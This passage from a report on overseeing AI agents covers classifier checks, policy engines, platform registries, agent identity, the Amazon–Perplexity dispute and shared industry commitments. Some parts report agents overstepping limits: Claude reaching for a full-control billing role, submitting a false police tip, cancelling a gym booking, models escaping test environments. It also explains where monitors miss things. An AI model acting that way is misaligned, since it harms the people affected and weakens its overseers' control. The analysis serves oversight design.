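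In Anthropic's tests of other arrangements, adding Claude's explanations and the tool results made the classifier worse at judging cases in which Claude had gone too far. When given only the actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The arrangement Anthropic chose also has a drawback. If Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether Claude looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic has since filled some gaps of this kind by having Claude Code collect facts itself and pass them to the classifier. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any.

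A separate check scans web pages, files and tool results before Claude reads them. If something resembles an attempt to take control of the agent, the check adds a warning to Claude to treat the material with suspicion and keep to the user's request. It does not remove the material, so the classifier remains the check that can stop a resulting action.

Claude can also hand part of a job to another agent, which makes it harder to tell what the user authorized, because Claude's instructions to that agent look like a user's. The classifier therefore reviews the task before Claude hands it over, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison. It also reviews the second agent's work at the end and attaches a warning if it finds a problem.

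When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt instead of ending the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In sessions with no user present, Anthropic's original design ended the process at that point. The current version refuses the action but lets Claude carry on. This seems worse, because the limit was there to stop an agent that kept attempting something it should not do. If the check returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. Kaptein and colleagues recommend the same default for a policy engine that breaks down.

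### Which requirements software can test

Neither design can enforce every rule a company might write. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) sorts the requirements for an imaginary purchasing agent by whether software could enforce them during a task.

| Requirement | Can software enforce it during the task? | Where Koch places the control |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders. | Yes | A restricted vendor directory, and a check of the vendor's ID before each order |
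| Purchases above €5,000 need a person's approval. | Yes | A stop before the order, with a record of who approved it |
| The agent may use only the systems that purchasing requires. | Largely | Narrow logins set up in advance, and a check on each tool and action |
| Someone must be able to trace and replay every action that changes a record. | Largely | Logging during the task, and review afterwards |
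| The ranking of suppliers should be "fair, explainable, and contestable". | No | The design of the ranking method, regular audits, and human review of exceptions |

Koch asks whether the software has the facts it needs before the action, whether the rule is clear enough to apply without much judgement, and whether a later correction would come too late. To apply this test, he breaks each requirement into seven parts. In the first requirement, the purchasing agent (who acts) tries to create an order (the action) with a vendor (what it affects). The vendor must be on the approved list (the condition). The software allows or denies the order (the decision) and keeps a signed record (the evidence), and the purchasing department is responsible for the rule (the owner).

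The fairness requirement fails at the condition, because nobody can write one that is true exactly when a ranking is fair. The company could substitute a rule that software can test, such as requiring the agent to collect three quotes, but the agent could do that and still favour one supplier for a bad reason. Koch warns about translations that reduce a broad requirement to a misleading rule of thumb. The company might see its agent pass the check every time and stop auditing the rankings.

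Hong and colleagues examined 126 safety and security requirements for the airline, in-car and medical agents, and concluded that fixed checks could enforce 74% of them. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it. The same kind of check would have protected the gym member whose place an agent cancelled. The requirements that fixed checks could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, avoiding made-up information, the order of its questions to the customer, and common sense, such as judging whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation.

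The 74% figure is probably too high for a typical company. Hong and colleagues chose two of the three rule sets because they were clear enough to verify, and had a language model write the third to be verifiable too. Of the 80 benchmarks they reviewed, 61% gave the agent no safety or security rules.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,361 rules that people had written for agents in the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. For 83% of them, software could in principle observe whether the agent complied, although 16% of all the rules required it to keep track of several events, as with "run tests before committing". The other 17% concerned only how the agent reasons or communicates. Only about a quarter of the observable rules named everything a check would need. The rest depended on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs the tests, or of the current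 task, such as whether the user had given approval. Someone would have to supply that information before software could check those rules.

### How the two designs compare

A policy engine is more predictable than the classifier because it gives the same answer to the same inputs, and an auditor can read the rule behind each answer. The classifier interprets prose, and when Anthropic's servers carry out the review, they may apply built-in rules that differ from the ones a user can print out. If a user tells Claude "don't push", the classifier will enforce that limit, but the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic advises users who need a hard guarantee to write a fixed rule.

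A predictable rule can still be wrong. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn written customer-service policies into fixed checks. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two that the agent needed to authenticate anyone, so the agent would have had to refuse every customer. A person would have understood that the clause did not apply to those two tools.

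The classifier covers more unforeseen situations than a policy engine does. Before Claude submitted a form that sent the police a false tip, nobody had thought to forbid it to submit forms, so a policy engine would have had no rule against it. In a case inside Anthropic, somebody asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. The classifier blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. A fixed rule could forbid that role, but it would also stop an administrator who needed it.

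The policy engine is better than auto mode's classifier at applying rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions. The classifier doesn't normally receive the record of which files Claude has read, so it cannot directly apply a rule against sending email outside the company after reading a confidential file. It has to judge the email by its destination, its visible content and what the user asked for.

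Coverage also depends on where a company puts the check. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) lists four common places: inside the agent's code, at a gateway in front of its tools, on its network connection, and in a step that runs before each tool call. A company with several kinds of agent may need more than one, and has to make sure the same rule gives the same result in each. Zheng and colleagues put their check in the operating system, where it can also observe commands that run inside a program the agent started. This slowed ordinary agent work by about 2%.

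Fixed rules take far less time to run. FORGE typically reaches a decision in less than a millisecond. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a rival design in which a model reviews every action that changes a record, tasks took 74% longer on average. Auto mode avoids much of this delay by sending only some actions to the classifier and settling most of those in the quick first stage.

The larger drawback of a check may be the work it prevents. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, Palumbo and colleagues found that an agent without their engine completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. The agent completed only 33.2% under a coarse rule that blocked any important action once it had read untrusted material. A finer rule, which tested whether the user had asked for the action and where its details came from, raised this to 62.5%, but that is still a large loss of ordinary office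 work for a company that wants its agents to do it.

In customer service, however, fixed checks have tended to improve results. FORGE raised success on simulated airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%. Hong and colleagues found no loss on any of their three sets of tasks, and on the in-car tasks success rose from 59% to 72%. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) suggests that checks help because some forbidden actions damage the records so badly that the agent can no longer complete the task. A blocked agent also learns why its action failed and can try again.

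The difference seems to depend on where the agent finds the details it needs. An airline agent mostly works with the customer's own booking, while an office agent often has to act on something it has just read. One of Yu and colleagues' rules allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. This blocks payments to an attacker's account, but it also blocks payment of a genuine bill if the account number appears only on the bill. A purchasing agent would have this problem with every new supplier.

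Maintaining fixed rules is the most demanding part of using them. Kaptein and colleagues suggest ready-made templates, so that a compliance officer only has to choose, say, which actions need approval. They also recommend running a new rule without enforcement at first to see what it would have blocked. Having a model write the rules saves labour but adds checking. Yu and colleagues' software found structural faults in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. After it repaired or discarded the faulty rules, the remaining set cut the share of record-changing actions that broke the airline's policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent also attempted only a third as many record-changing actions, so part of the improvement came from the agent doing less.

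Auto mode shifts much of the upkeep to Anthropic, which has expanded its default list from just over twenty blocked categories to more than forty. But a company using auto mode still has to describe its own systems, because only someone who knows its servers can correct mistakes in how the classifier identifies them. By default, for example, the classifier treats a server called "prod-db" as a live system that needs special care, but not one called "webprod01", because it recognizes "prod" only as a separate word.

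The two designs work well together. Auto mode already applies fixed rules before consulting the classifier, and Hong and colleagues recommend fixed checks wherever a requirement allows them and models for the rest. Fixed checks suit an agent with one job better than a general assistant, whose proper actions change with every request. For example, a general assistant should send money if the user wants to refund a customer, but doing so would be theft if the user only wanted a summary of the inbox.

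*Sapien*, a system from Google (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has a model write a new policy for each task. The model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so nothing the agent later encounters can influence the rules. Ordinary software then enforces them. For a refund, the policy might require the agent to read the recent transactions first, and then let it send money only to a sender, and only in an amount, listed there. When code cannot test a condition, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the software asks another model a narrow yes-or-no question.

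In tests with four models, agents under Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as agents without it. But the policy can only be as precise as the request. If an office manager tells the agent to "sort out the problem with the chair supplier", the model has little basis for deciding whether that includes a payment.

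## The case for oversight by the platforms agents run on

Each company that follows the advice so far has to separately list its agents, limit their logins, write rules and keep logs. Many of these companies rent their agents, or the models inside them, from the same few platforms. Supporters of platform oversight think those platforms should do much of this work once, for all their customers.

A platform's staff can also notice patterns that no single customer could. Suppose a fraudster hides the same payment instruction in quotes to 200 companies. Each company sees one odd payment request and may dismiss it as a glitch, but staff at the service that runs all 200 purchasing agents could find the pattern. Chan, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that some behaviour is a problem only in aggregate. One agent that moves money quickly may do no harm, but a vast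 number doing so at once could overload servers or contribute to a stock market crash. Collusion between agents to keep prices high might be visible only as correlated price movements.

Common rules could also ease the competitive pressure to let agents run unsupervised. If two rivals run their agents on the same platform and it requires a check, neither can gain by skipping it. This works only if they cannot easily move to a platform with laxer rules.

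Finally, a platform that finds a dangerous agent can stop it directly, whereas a regulator that hears about one has to trace its owner before it can do anything.

### What each kind of platform can see and stop

Several kinds of business count as platforms, and they can see very different things about the same agent. The table uses the purchasing agent from the chair example.

| Platform | What its operator can see | What it can stop | What it is likely to miss |
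|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The manager's request, the quotes the agent reads and every tool request it writes | Any single output, or the customer's whole account | Whether the order is normal for this company |
| Cloud or agent-building service | How much computing the agent uses and, if the service hosts the agent's connections, which tools it calls | The running agent and its connections | Most of what the agent does, if the company only rents the computers |
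| Business software suite | The records the agent reads or changes inside the suite | The agent's login, or a particular change | Anything the agent does elsewhere |
| Marketplace where the agent shops | The requests that reach the shop, from agents of many makers | An order, or all access to the shop | The manager's instructions, and sometimes the fact that the buyer is an agent |
| Connection protocol | Nothing, since a protocol is only a message format | Nothing directly, though its designers can require each message to carry an identifier | Whether the software at either end checks the identifier |

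The model provider has the fullest view because an agent's inputs and outputs pass through its servers. But some business customers pay for a promise that the provider will not keep records of this data. A company can also combine models from several providers, so each provider sees only part of the agent's work. And if one agent sends another a message containing malicious instructions, the first agent's provider does not see what the second agent does in response, which may be where the damage happens.

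The business software suite is probably the best of these places for a control on everyday mistakes, such as a wrong change to a contract, because the contract is stored there. The model provider is better placed to catch somebody who misuses many accounts at once.

A model provider can also decide who may use a model. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. No deployer could have imposed that restriction on everyone else. Such restrictions are blunt, however, because they keep out harmless users along with dangerous ones. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

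### One agent from registration to shutdown

Two research proposals describe most of the systems a platform would need to manage an agent throughout its life. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems outside the agent, which they compare to traffic lights and speed cameras rather than driver training. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, offer a reference design for central control, intended as a guide for research, not a finished product. Suppose the company buying desk chairs uses a platform that combines the two.

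The company enters its purchasing agent in a registry, which lists each agent's model, tools and owner. The agent gets its own identifier, because two copies of the same model can have different users, tools and instructions. The identifier links to what Chan and colleagues (2024) called an agent card, which can list the agent's goals and permissions, the companies that built and run it, its safety test results and any earlier incidents. The identifier needs cryptographic protection, or another agent could copy it.

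Next, the platform confirms the identity of somebody the law can hold to account, here the company and its office manager, and records their link to the identifier. The chair suppliers do not need to see the manager's name. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it if something goes wrong, much as internet providers can share a customer's details in a criminal investigation.

At this stage the agent still cannot reach anything, because access is off by default in Tran and colleagues' design. Each task comes with a narrow permission that names the destination, the type of data and the purpose. For the chairs, the agent might receive permission to send the delivery address to three named suppliers to get quotes. A central authority issues the permission in a form the agent cannot forge, and can withdraw it at any time. If the permission also expires when the chairs arrive, nobody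 can use it for a later fraud.

A central system called the control plane sets the rules for all the agents and is outside their reach. It sends the rules to a gateway beside each agent. Every tool call, file request and message to another agent passes through the gateway, which allows it, blocks it, removes part of it or refers it to a person. For example, the gateway might delete the company's maximum budget from an email to a supplier.

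Tran and colleagues borrow this arrangement from Ethane, an earlier computer network design in which a central controller set the policy and simple switches applied it. Ethane's designers argued that a network policy works only if all traffic passes through the point that enforces it. Likewise, if a programmer gives the purchasing agent a second internet connection to save time, the gateway can no longer protect the company.

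The platform and the tool providers keep logs as the agent works. The platform's log is better for showing how a tool affected the agent, and a tool provider's log is better for showing what the agent did to the tool. An investigator can use the agent's identifier to match the two logs. If the purchasing agent creates a helper to compare delivery times, the helper's identifier links it to the purchasing agent.

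Suppose a supplier complains about a strange request to change its bank details and passes on the agent's identifier. The platform looks up the card, warns the company and suspends the agent's permissions. It also has to stop the helper, but in 2024 Chan and colleagues wrote that there were no methods for telling when an agent had created another one. A platform that refuses to run unregistered agents would avoid part of that difficulty, but only for helpers that run on its own service.

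The platform or a bank may be able to reverse some of an agent's actions, such as a fraudulent payment, but neither can undo the disclosure of a rival's confidential price to a supplier. Easy reversal also gives companies less reason to watch their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest treating reversal like insurance, in which the company pays a premium and part of each loss.

When the company retires the agent, it closes the registry entry and withdraws any remaining access. It should keep the logs, because some harm appears only later. If a new agent takes over the old one's memory and continues its work, an investigator may need the records of both.

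A company could do most of this without a platform. Tran and colleagues place the control plane inside the company that uses the agents, and the Singapore framework already recommends that companies issue and track agent identities centrally. A platform's advantage is mostly practical, because it can offer the whole system to a business, such as a dental practice, that would never build its own.

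### NIST and a common standard for identity

A company can benefit from a gateway or a way of reversing payments even if no other company has one, but an identifier is useful only if suppliers, the bank and other platforms recognise it, so they need an agreed format.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for information on agent security by March 9 and for comments on a concept paper about identity by April 2, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

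Agents are difficult to oversee because they may run continuously, trigger further actions and use several systems in sequence. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that NIST is studying how to authenticate such agents, set the scope of their permissions and log their actions. NIST planned to extend existing security frameworks while examining whether agents need new ones.

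The initiative relies on industry to lead, so the platforms are likely to help write the standards they will later follow. That makes adoption more likely but may also lead to lenient standards. The standards could still become hard to avoid, since Pillsbury expects them to influence what buyers require and how supervisors treat financial institutions.

Giving an agent an identity does not ensure that it behaves well. In the six agencies' procurement scenario, the agent that approved the attacker's payments would have had a valid identifier throughout. Gunter Ollmann of Cobalt Labs, which tests security by simulating attacks, told SiliconANGLE that "standards alone will not prevent abuse" and called for continuous testing alongside them. His company sells such testing, but the scenario supports his point.

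### Amazon, Perplexity and the right to turn agents away

All this assumes that agents will identify themselves. Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity shows why an agent's maker might prefer not to. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

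Amazon then put up a technical barrier to Comet on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter dated October 31, Kaba (2025) told Perplexity on Amazon's behalf to stop using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's sites. Amazon sued in November under federal and California computer-crime laws.

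In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had. The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold the following week.

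On August 4, the appeals court threw out the order. The ruling rests on how Comet works, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the user's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. On September 10, the court rejected a further request from Amazon (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

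The ruling doesn't give agents a right to enter any website they like. The court limited it to the meaning of "access" in these laws and the facts before it, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has since made two moves that rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on September 20 Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, with a message that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use. The next day it filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

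If Amazon succeeds, whoever sends the agent may bear the responsibility. A company whose purchasing agent buys chairs from a shop that bans agents could breach the shop's terms. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman is wary of such bans because people might have to check for permission before visiting any service. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a preference that Amazon has stated so clearly.

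Amazon's reasons are partly about safety and partly commercial. It complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta says the agent cannot see passwords. It also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. A shop that can block unsafe agents could also block agents that ignore its recommendations.

It is reasonable to ask an agent to identify itself, but Perplexity could also reasonably expect Comet to be blocked if it did. An identity scheme therefore has to offer agents something in return. Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels", separate entrances to a website where agents might get faster responses and higher request limits. In 2025, they thought these channels would be attractive because agents had trouble with websites designed for people, but warned that this might not last. Comet and Muse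 already shop on such websites, so a channel now has to offer considerably more than pages that are easier to read.

### Platforms earn money when agents act

Many platforms earn more when their customers' agents do more, so they can lose money by stopping an agent. Chan and colleagues suspect that AI companies may hesitate to let users limit profitable activities, such as making purchases or viewing advertisements. They compare this with social media companies, which have not given users fine control over how much sensational material they see.

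A platform could also certify agents without checking them properly. TRUSTe, later called TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies but often skipped checks it claimed to make. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. An agent registry that accepts whatever a developer enters could have the same effect.

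Defenders can reply that trust is part of what platforms sell. Ride-hailing services verify their drivers because passengers would otherwise stay away. Platforms can also lose money to anonymous accounts. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it with fake accounts. Anthropic gave up potential sales when it restricted Mythos Preview.

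These replies are convincing when the platform or its paying customers would suffer the harm. They are much less convincing when an outsider would suffer it, such as the gym member who lost a place in a class. Moving oversight from the deployer to a platform does not remove that weakness.

### Privacy and the power to exclude

If agents do much of a company's work, a record of what they do is close to a record of what its staff do. It may include salaries, legal advice and plans for new products. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or platforms could abuse such records for surveillance, and that watching the customers of the few dominant cloud providers would amount to watching much of society.

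A platform can monitor agents without creating a lasting record, by using a filter that checks each action as it happens. Some cloud providers already combine abuse monitoring with a promise not to log, though one such promise, from Google, still allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours. A filter without logs finds only what it can recognise at the time, so it would stop a payment to a known fraudster but probably miss a hiring agent that slowly develops a bias.

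A platform that keeps logs can limit who reads them and in what detail. A regulator studying how widely companies use agents needs only totals. An investigator looking into a stolen payment needs names, and could be required to show a compelling reason before getting them. This seems a fair compromise for businesses, which already hand over financial records on similar terms. These limits protect businesses less well from the platform itself, which can read everything it stores unless technical safeguards prevent it.

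The threat to competition is harder to answer. If banks and shops accept only agents from a few approved platforms, companies will have to use those platforms even if the agents suit them badly. A business that works in a less common language, for example, might find no approved agent that handles it well. A dominant platform could also refuse to recognise its rivals' identifiers. In 2025, Chan and colleagues compared a similar problem to that of restaurants, which cannot move their profiles from Yelp to Google.

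The best remedy is an agent identity that no single platform controls. In 2024, Chan and colleagues pointed to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites and has helped make secure connections more common across the web. A similar body could issue agent identifiers to any company that meets an open standard, including one that runs its own agents. This would address exclusion by a registry, but a shop like Amazon could still refuse an agent it recognises.

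### One fault can spread to every customer

Central control also means that a single mistake or break-in can harm many companies. If a platform sends out a bad rule or suspends the wrong group of agents, thousands of companies may be unable to pay their suppliers on the same morning. An attacker who breaks into the registry could learn which agents handle large sums and which websites they visit, then plant malicious instructions on those websites.

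A shared system is also hard to replace once everybody depends on it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. It does not verify routes, so any network can claim a route it does not have. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube inside the country accidentally took it down worldwide. A verifiable version exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it, partly because each gains little until enough others switch.

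Good design can contain some of this. In Tran and colleagues' architecture, the control plane distributes the rules but takes no part in individual decisions, so the gateways could presumably keep working for a while if it went down. They would still apply a bad rule if the control plane sent them one, but a platform can reduce that danger by trying a new rule on a few customers first. Companies can also keep some limits outside the platform, such as a daily cap on payments that their bank enforces.

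Shared systems can spread failures, but they can also limit them. If malicious instructions begin passing from agent to agent, a shopping website with a separate channel for agents could temporarily close that channel while people continued to shop. Without a separate channel, the website would have to guess which visitors were agents or shut everyone out.

### Agents outside the platforms

A company can avoid the model providers by downloading an open-weight model, which its developer has released for anyone to run. If the agent runs on the company's own computers, no provider sees its requests and no outside registry can switch it off. In 2024, Chan and colleagues still expected platforms to cover a substantial share of agents, because the most capable models were available only as a service and renting was often more convenient. But a purchasing agent does not need the most capable model,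 so this argument weakens as downloadable models improve.

Cloud companies could cover part of the gap. Running thousands of agents takes a lot of computing power, and a cloud company that notices such a deployment could ask the customer to show that the agents have identifiers and are monitored. This would not cover a single agent running on an office server.

The stronger reply is that a self-hosted agent still has to deal with other people's systems. A bank could refuse payments from any agent without a recognised identifier, and a laboratory supplier could refuse such an agent's orders for dangerous chemicals. Agents can pose as human customers, however, and tests to tell people from software are unreliable. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that services could require proof of a human identity for high-risk actions, as banks already do when they open accounts. They would limit this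 requirement to the riskiest services, because applying it everywhere would bring back the worries about privacy and competition.

Reports from the people and companies an agent deals with could also help, since they may be the only outsiders who see what it does. But a supplier who receives a fraudulent order from an anonymous agent has little to report beyond the order.

Governments could encourage registration by treating companies that register more leniently if something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary standards may not deter or expose malicious users. This is a serious gap for crime in general, but a smaller one for agents in ordinary companies. A business that hosts its own purchasing agent still has a bank and suppliers that can insist on knowing which company they are dealing with.

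## The case for shared commitments to limit agents

Supporters of shared commitments want companies to promise one another, their customers or a government that they will all keep to certain limits on agents. If only one bank refuses payments from unidentified agents, for example, companies that dislike the rule can move their accounts elsewhere, but they cannot do so if every bank refuses. Software companies that supervise their coding agents also risk losing customers to less careful rivals.

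Such promises can take effect sooner than laws. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024. The White House obtained safety promises from seven AI companies in July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Promises can also apply across borders. A legislature has little power over a developer that does no business in its territory, but a multinational can promise that none of its agents, in any country, will pay a new supplier without a person's approval. Promises are also easier to drop than laws, which helps when a promise turns out to be a bad one. Unfortunately, this also makes it easier for companies to abandon good promises, and AI companies have a mixed record of keeping theirs.

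### Who could promise what

A developer can limit how capable its models become, or hold a model back until it has suitable safeguards. In May 2026, NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the government since 2024 and have renegotiated them. Agreeing to testing is a smaller commitment than agreeing to hold back a model that does badly in testing.

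A deployer can promise that its agents will take no irreversible action without a person's approval, or that it will keep them away from certain systems. For example, Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations in October 2026. The suspension covers only Anthropic's own tests, but it is clear enough that an auditor could easily check it.

Large buyers can write limits into their contracts. A hotel chain that orders thousands of chairs could refuse to deal with a furniture company whose AI sales agent can alter contracts unsupervised. In March 2025, a community of European public buyers published updated model clauses for AI contracts. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies can choose whether to use the clauses, but if they do, a supplier that wants the order has to accept them.

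Insurers can make safeguards a condition of cover. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025, with input from several AI companies and more than 250 Fortune 500 executives. AIUC also sells insurance for agents, which gives companies a financial reason to pass the audit. Insurers can also withdraw cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers have more reason than most to care about harm to outsiders, because liability insurance pays for it. But this reason disappears when the loss is too small for anyone to claim, such as losing a place in a gym class.

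Investors can vote on company policy or put their money elsewhere. At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, the AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions and an Apple shareholder, proposed that the company report on its use of AI. The proposal asked only for disclosure, and it failed with more than a third of the votes. Investors may also prefer speed to caution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". He presumably expected such decisions to be harder with public shareholders.

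Workers can bargain for limits. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in February 2025 that kept a ban on fully automated port equipment. An office union could demand that people, not agents, approve payments. Workers with scarce skills have some leverage even without a union. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Amodei is judging his own strategy, however. The strategy can also only spread practices that job candidates have heard of, and few people choose an employer based on the approval settings for its purchasing agent.

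### Government-convened pledges, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House pledge to test their models before release, with help from outside experts, and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect their models from theft, help people recognise AI-generated content and report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. The testers were to consider what might happen when models used tools, so agents were already part of the discussion. However, O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press at the time that the companies did not specify who would audit them or hold them accountable.

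At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included Zhipu from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, so the pledge covered a group of companies that no single legislature could have reached. But each company set its own thresholds, so it could set them high enough that it would never have to stop.

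The most recent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should:

- monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways;
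- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- have an independent outsider assess them as well;
- have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The provision on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments. The accord came within months of the problem it addressed, which supports the argument about speed. It was also easy to sign because, according to Deutscher, the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

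The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This may prove the most useful part, because they can use the meetings to negotiate more exact commitments. Altman has already cited it as a reason for the companies to discuss OpenAI's latest proposal. Industry bodies can do similar work without government involvement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, in the same month as the 2023 pledge. Such bodies know the technology well, but they normally need broad agreement among their members, so their standards tend to be limited to what the least willing members will accept.

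### A promise that binds only when others join

Companies can avoid the danger of going first by making a conditional commitment, which binds them only once enough others have made it. Suppose five software companies run agents that can change their customers' live systems. Requiring a person to approve every irreversible change would slow work, costing each company that adopts the rule $3 million a year. Each adoption would also earn each of the five companies an extra $1 million a year, because fewer accidents would make customers more willing to buy such software.

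If all five companies adopt the rule, each gains $5 million and pays $3 million, so each is $2 million better off. But a company that adopts it alone gains $1 million and pays $3 million. Whatever the others do, a company is $2 million worse off if it adopts the rule than if it doesn't. No company that cared only about profit would therefore make an ordinary promise to adopt it.

Now suppose the promise takes effect when four companies have signed. The table shows what one company receives each year, depending on how many of the other four have signed when the list closes.

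| Others who sign | If this company stays out | If this company signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | $0 | $0, since the promise never takes effect |
| 3 | $0 | $4 million − $3 million = $1 million |
| 4 | $4 million | $5 million − $3 million = $2 million |

Signing early is now much safer, because a company pays nothing unless three others join it. If three have signed, the fourth gains by completing the group. The fifth then does better by staying out, because it gets the benefits for free. Since every company would like to be the one that stays out, they might all wait for the others. Requiring all five signatures would remove the free ride but let any one company block the agreement. With a threshold of three, the members could gain nothing, because three savings of $1 million only just cover the cost.

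The companies also need a rule for leaving. If one of four signatories leaves and the other three carry on, the company that left gets $3 million a year instead of $1 million. If the agreement lapses when membership falls below four, that company gets nothing, so it has a good reason to stay. However, this works only if the others can tell when a company has stopped keeping the promise, because a company that secretly drops its approval checks also gets $3 million.

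Governments already use such conditions in treaties. The Paris climate agreement could take effect only after at least 55 countries, accounting for at least 55% of global emissions, had joined. It did so in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a condition that works in the opposite direction, allowing the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This protects OpenAI from being left behind, but if other companies adopted the same clause, one careless rival could loosen everyone's limits, which a threshold of four out of five companies would prevent.

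Companies may also need legal permission to make such agreements, because competition law restricts deals between rivals to limit what they sell. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that some ways of coordinating to slow AI development are legally difficult and would need government support. An agreement to require approval before irreversible actions should be easier to defend than one to delay new models, since the companies would still compete on everything else.

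### Altman and Brockman's agreed limits

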